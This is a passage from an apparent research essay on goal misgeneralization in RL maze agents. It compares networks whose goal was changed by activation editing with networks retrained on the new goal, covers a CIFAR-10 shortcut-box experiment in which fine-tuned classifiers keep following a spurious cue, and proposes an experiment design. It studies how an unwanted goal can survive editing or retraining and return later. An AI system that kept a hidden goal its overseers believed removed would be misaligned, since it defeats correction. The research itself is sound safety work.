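In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) give a more formal way to check which features a network relies on. They call a network invariant to a change in its inputs, such as randomising the background of an image, if the change doesn't raise its average loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. A corner-seeking network, for instance, should be invariant to moving the cheese.

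Because this test uses only behaviour, it doesn't require the two networks to share coordinates, and an interpretationist could accept it. But it shows only whether a network depends on a feature, not how. If one mouse were attracted to cheese and another avoided it, moving the cheese would change how both behaved, and the test could count them as similar.

### When the retrained network has the wrong goal

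Retraining can also fail to change what a network relies on, even though the retrained network has served as the standard so far. Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures, 60% of which had an added small box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The last column shows how often a classifier chose the class indicated by the box when the picture showed something else.

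| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, box in its usual place | Accuracy, box in a random place | Follows the box over the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier could recognise pictures without boxes, but it still followed the box whenever there was one. Following the box never caused errors on the new training data, so fine-tuning did not remove the behaviour. An edit that made the original classifier ignore boxes would probably not match this retrained classifier, and would be closer to what the researchers wanted.

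The second method, based on work by Lubana and colleagues, measures the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t from 0 to 1. There is a barrier if the loss at some t is higher than the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after matching up the networks' units, the networks must use different mechanisms. They show this for a simplified one-hidden-layer network and support it with experiments on larger ones.

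In those experiments, fine-tuning with small or medium learning rates generally produced no barrier and left the old mechanism in place, while a large learning rate produced a barrier and made the classifier ignore the box. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is designed to create a barrier and to bring each class's average representations with and without boxes closer together. The same check would take little compute for a fine-tuned maze network. If there were no barrier between it and the original, researchers should suspect that the old mechanism had survived. This would not prove it, because networks with different mechanisms can sometimes lack a barrier.

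In the maze setting, this mistake would be to fine-tune the n = 5 network with the cheese always in the corner square. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner would earn the same reward in every maze, so the reward would not push the network to stop seeking the cheese.

Adding a few mazes that separate the goals may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this for an agent whose total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. If pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward in only a fraction α of the training mazes, an agent that always pursues it loses at most α on average. If α is 1% and training stops once the agent is within 2% of the best possible average, training could end with an agent that has the wrong goal.

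The paper studies an alternative, minimax regret training, which focuses on the mazes where the agent currently falls furthest short of the best possible agent. In theory this prevents the problem, and in experiments it was more robust than ordinary training, but it did not always succeed. For the corner objective, a simpler precaution is to make sure most training mazes separate the two goals.

Even then, the retrained network may keep some of its old preferences. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* compared 12 agents trained to seek one object with 96 that were then fine-tuned to seek a second. The fine-tuned agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent trained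 on a black cross and then on a red one might therefore seek any cross. Swapping the order of the two stages could also change the final preferences considerably.

Training from scratch removes the influence of an earlier goal, but it doesn't determine which features of the target the agent will pursue. The agents trained on a single object generally responded more to its shape than to its colour. If a retrained network has the wrong goal, an edited network that matches it probably has the wrong goal too, and one that doesn't match may be better.

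### An experiment on the maze network

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between the internals of an edited agent and those of an agent retrained on the new goal. Searches of arXiv for papers posted since 2025 turned up none.

Two studies are near misses. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers gave a patch of one room the same internal representation as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. This edit has the same ambiguity as the one to channel 55, since it makes a place look like the goal without changing what the agent seeks. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) freezes the weights of a robot-control network and trains a second network to edit its activations. The second network is trained by reinforcement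 learning on the new behaviour, so its edits are partly a form of retraining.

The following design would test the maze network directly. The target objective is again to go to the top-right corner and ignore the cheese.

| Group | How to produce it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Train with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Starting point |
| Edited | Subtract the original's cheese vector and add its top-right vector | Network under test |
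| Original without cheese | Erase the cheese from the original's input | Shows the effect of losing information about the cheese |
| Fine-tuned | Train the original further, rewarding only the corner and placing worthless cheese anywhere | Retrained network that shares the original's history |
| From scratch | Train new networks on the same reward as the fine-tuned group | Retrained network that never sought cheese |
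| Sham edit | Apply the same kind of edit to the networks trained from scratch | Side effects of editing |

Each trained group needs at least ten seeds. The existing n = 5 network took 200 million training steps on 100,000 mazes, so the full experiment would be substantial but feasible. The existing n = 5 and n = 1 networks would be enough for a pilot, but with only one of each, the pilot couldn't measure variation between seeds.

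Researchers would first adjust the strength of the edit until the edited network's action probabilities matched those of the retrained networks as closely as possible on one set of mazes. They would then test all the groups on new mazes, including some with cheese beside the route. To compare internals, they would measure debiased CKA and the shift cosine in the layers after the edit, and check whether the edited network fell within the range of the retrained ones. When comparing the cheese vector's effect with that of erasing the cheese, they should leave out the starting square, where the two are identical by construction.

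Restoring the cheese signal after the edited layer would be the most informative experiment. Researchers would run the original network on a maze with cheese, copy the activations that encode the cheese's location from a later layer, and insert them into the edited and fine-tuned networks. The edited network should turn towards the cheese, because its later layers are unchanged. It is unclear how the fine-tuned networks would respond.

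If the retrained networks did not respond to the restored signal, but still responded to other activations copied from the original, this would suggest that retraining had removed the pull towards cheese, whereas the edit had only blocked the information. The equivalence claim would then fail, and the difference could affect behaviour. Cheese-seeking could return in the edited network whenever information about the cheese got past the edit, for example through a circuit that the edit did not cover.

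If the fine-tuned networks also turned towards the cheese, retraining would not have removed the old goal either. The edited network might then match them very well even though both still had that goal. The networks trained from scratch would be the better standard in that case, although inserting the signal into them would require a map between the two sets of activations.

The edited network might also fall outside the retrained networks' range on the internal measures even though no arrangement of cheese drew it off course. The sham edit would help show whether the difference was a side effect of editing. If it wasn't, the edited network might have another way of seeking the corner, or it might still have its old goal, which the tests didn't trigger. Relearning speed could help distinguish these two possibilities.

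This design tests the mechanistic claim less well because the corner is a nearly fixed target. The mazes with coloured objects would be a better test. Researchers could edit an agent that seeks a red cross so that it seeks a blue ring, score its preferences over all 276 pairs, and compare the scores with those of agents trained to seek the blue ring. They would also need to swap activations between the agents to see whether the target's position has the same effect in both. But they would first have to find an edit that works on these agents.
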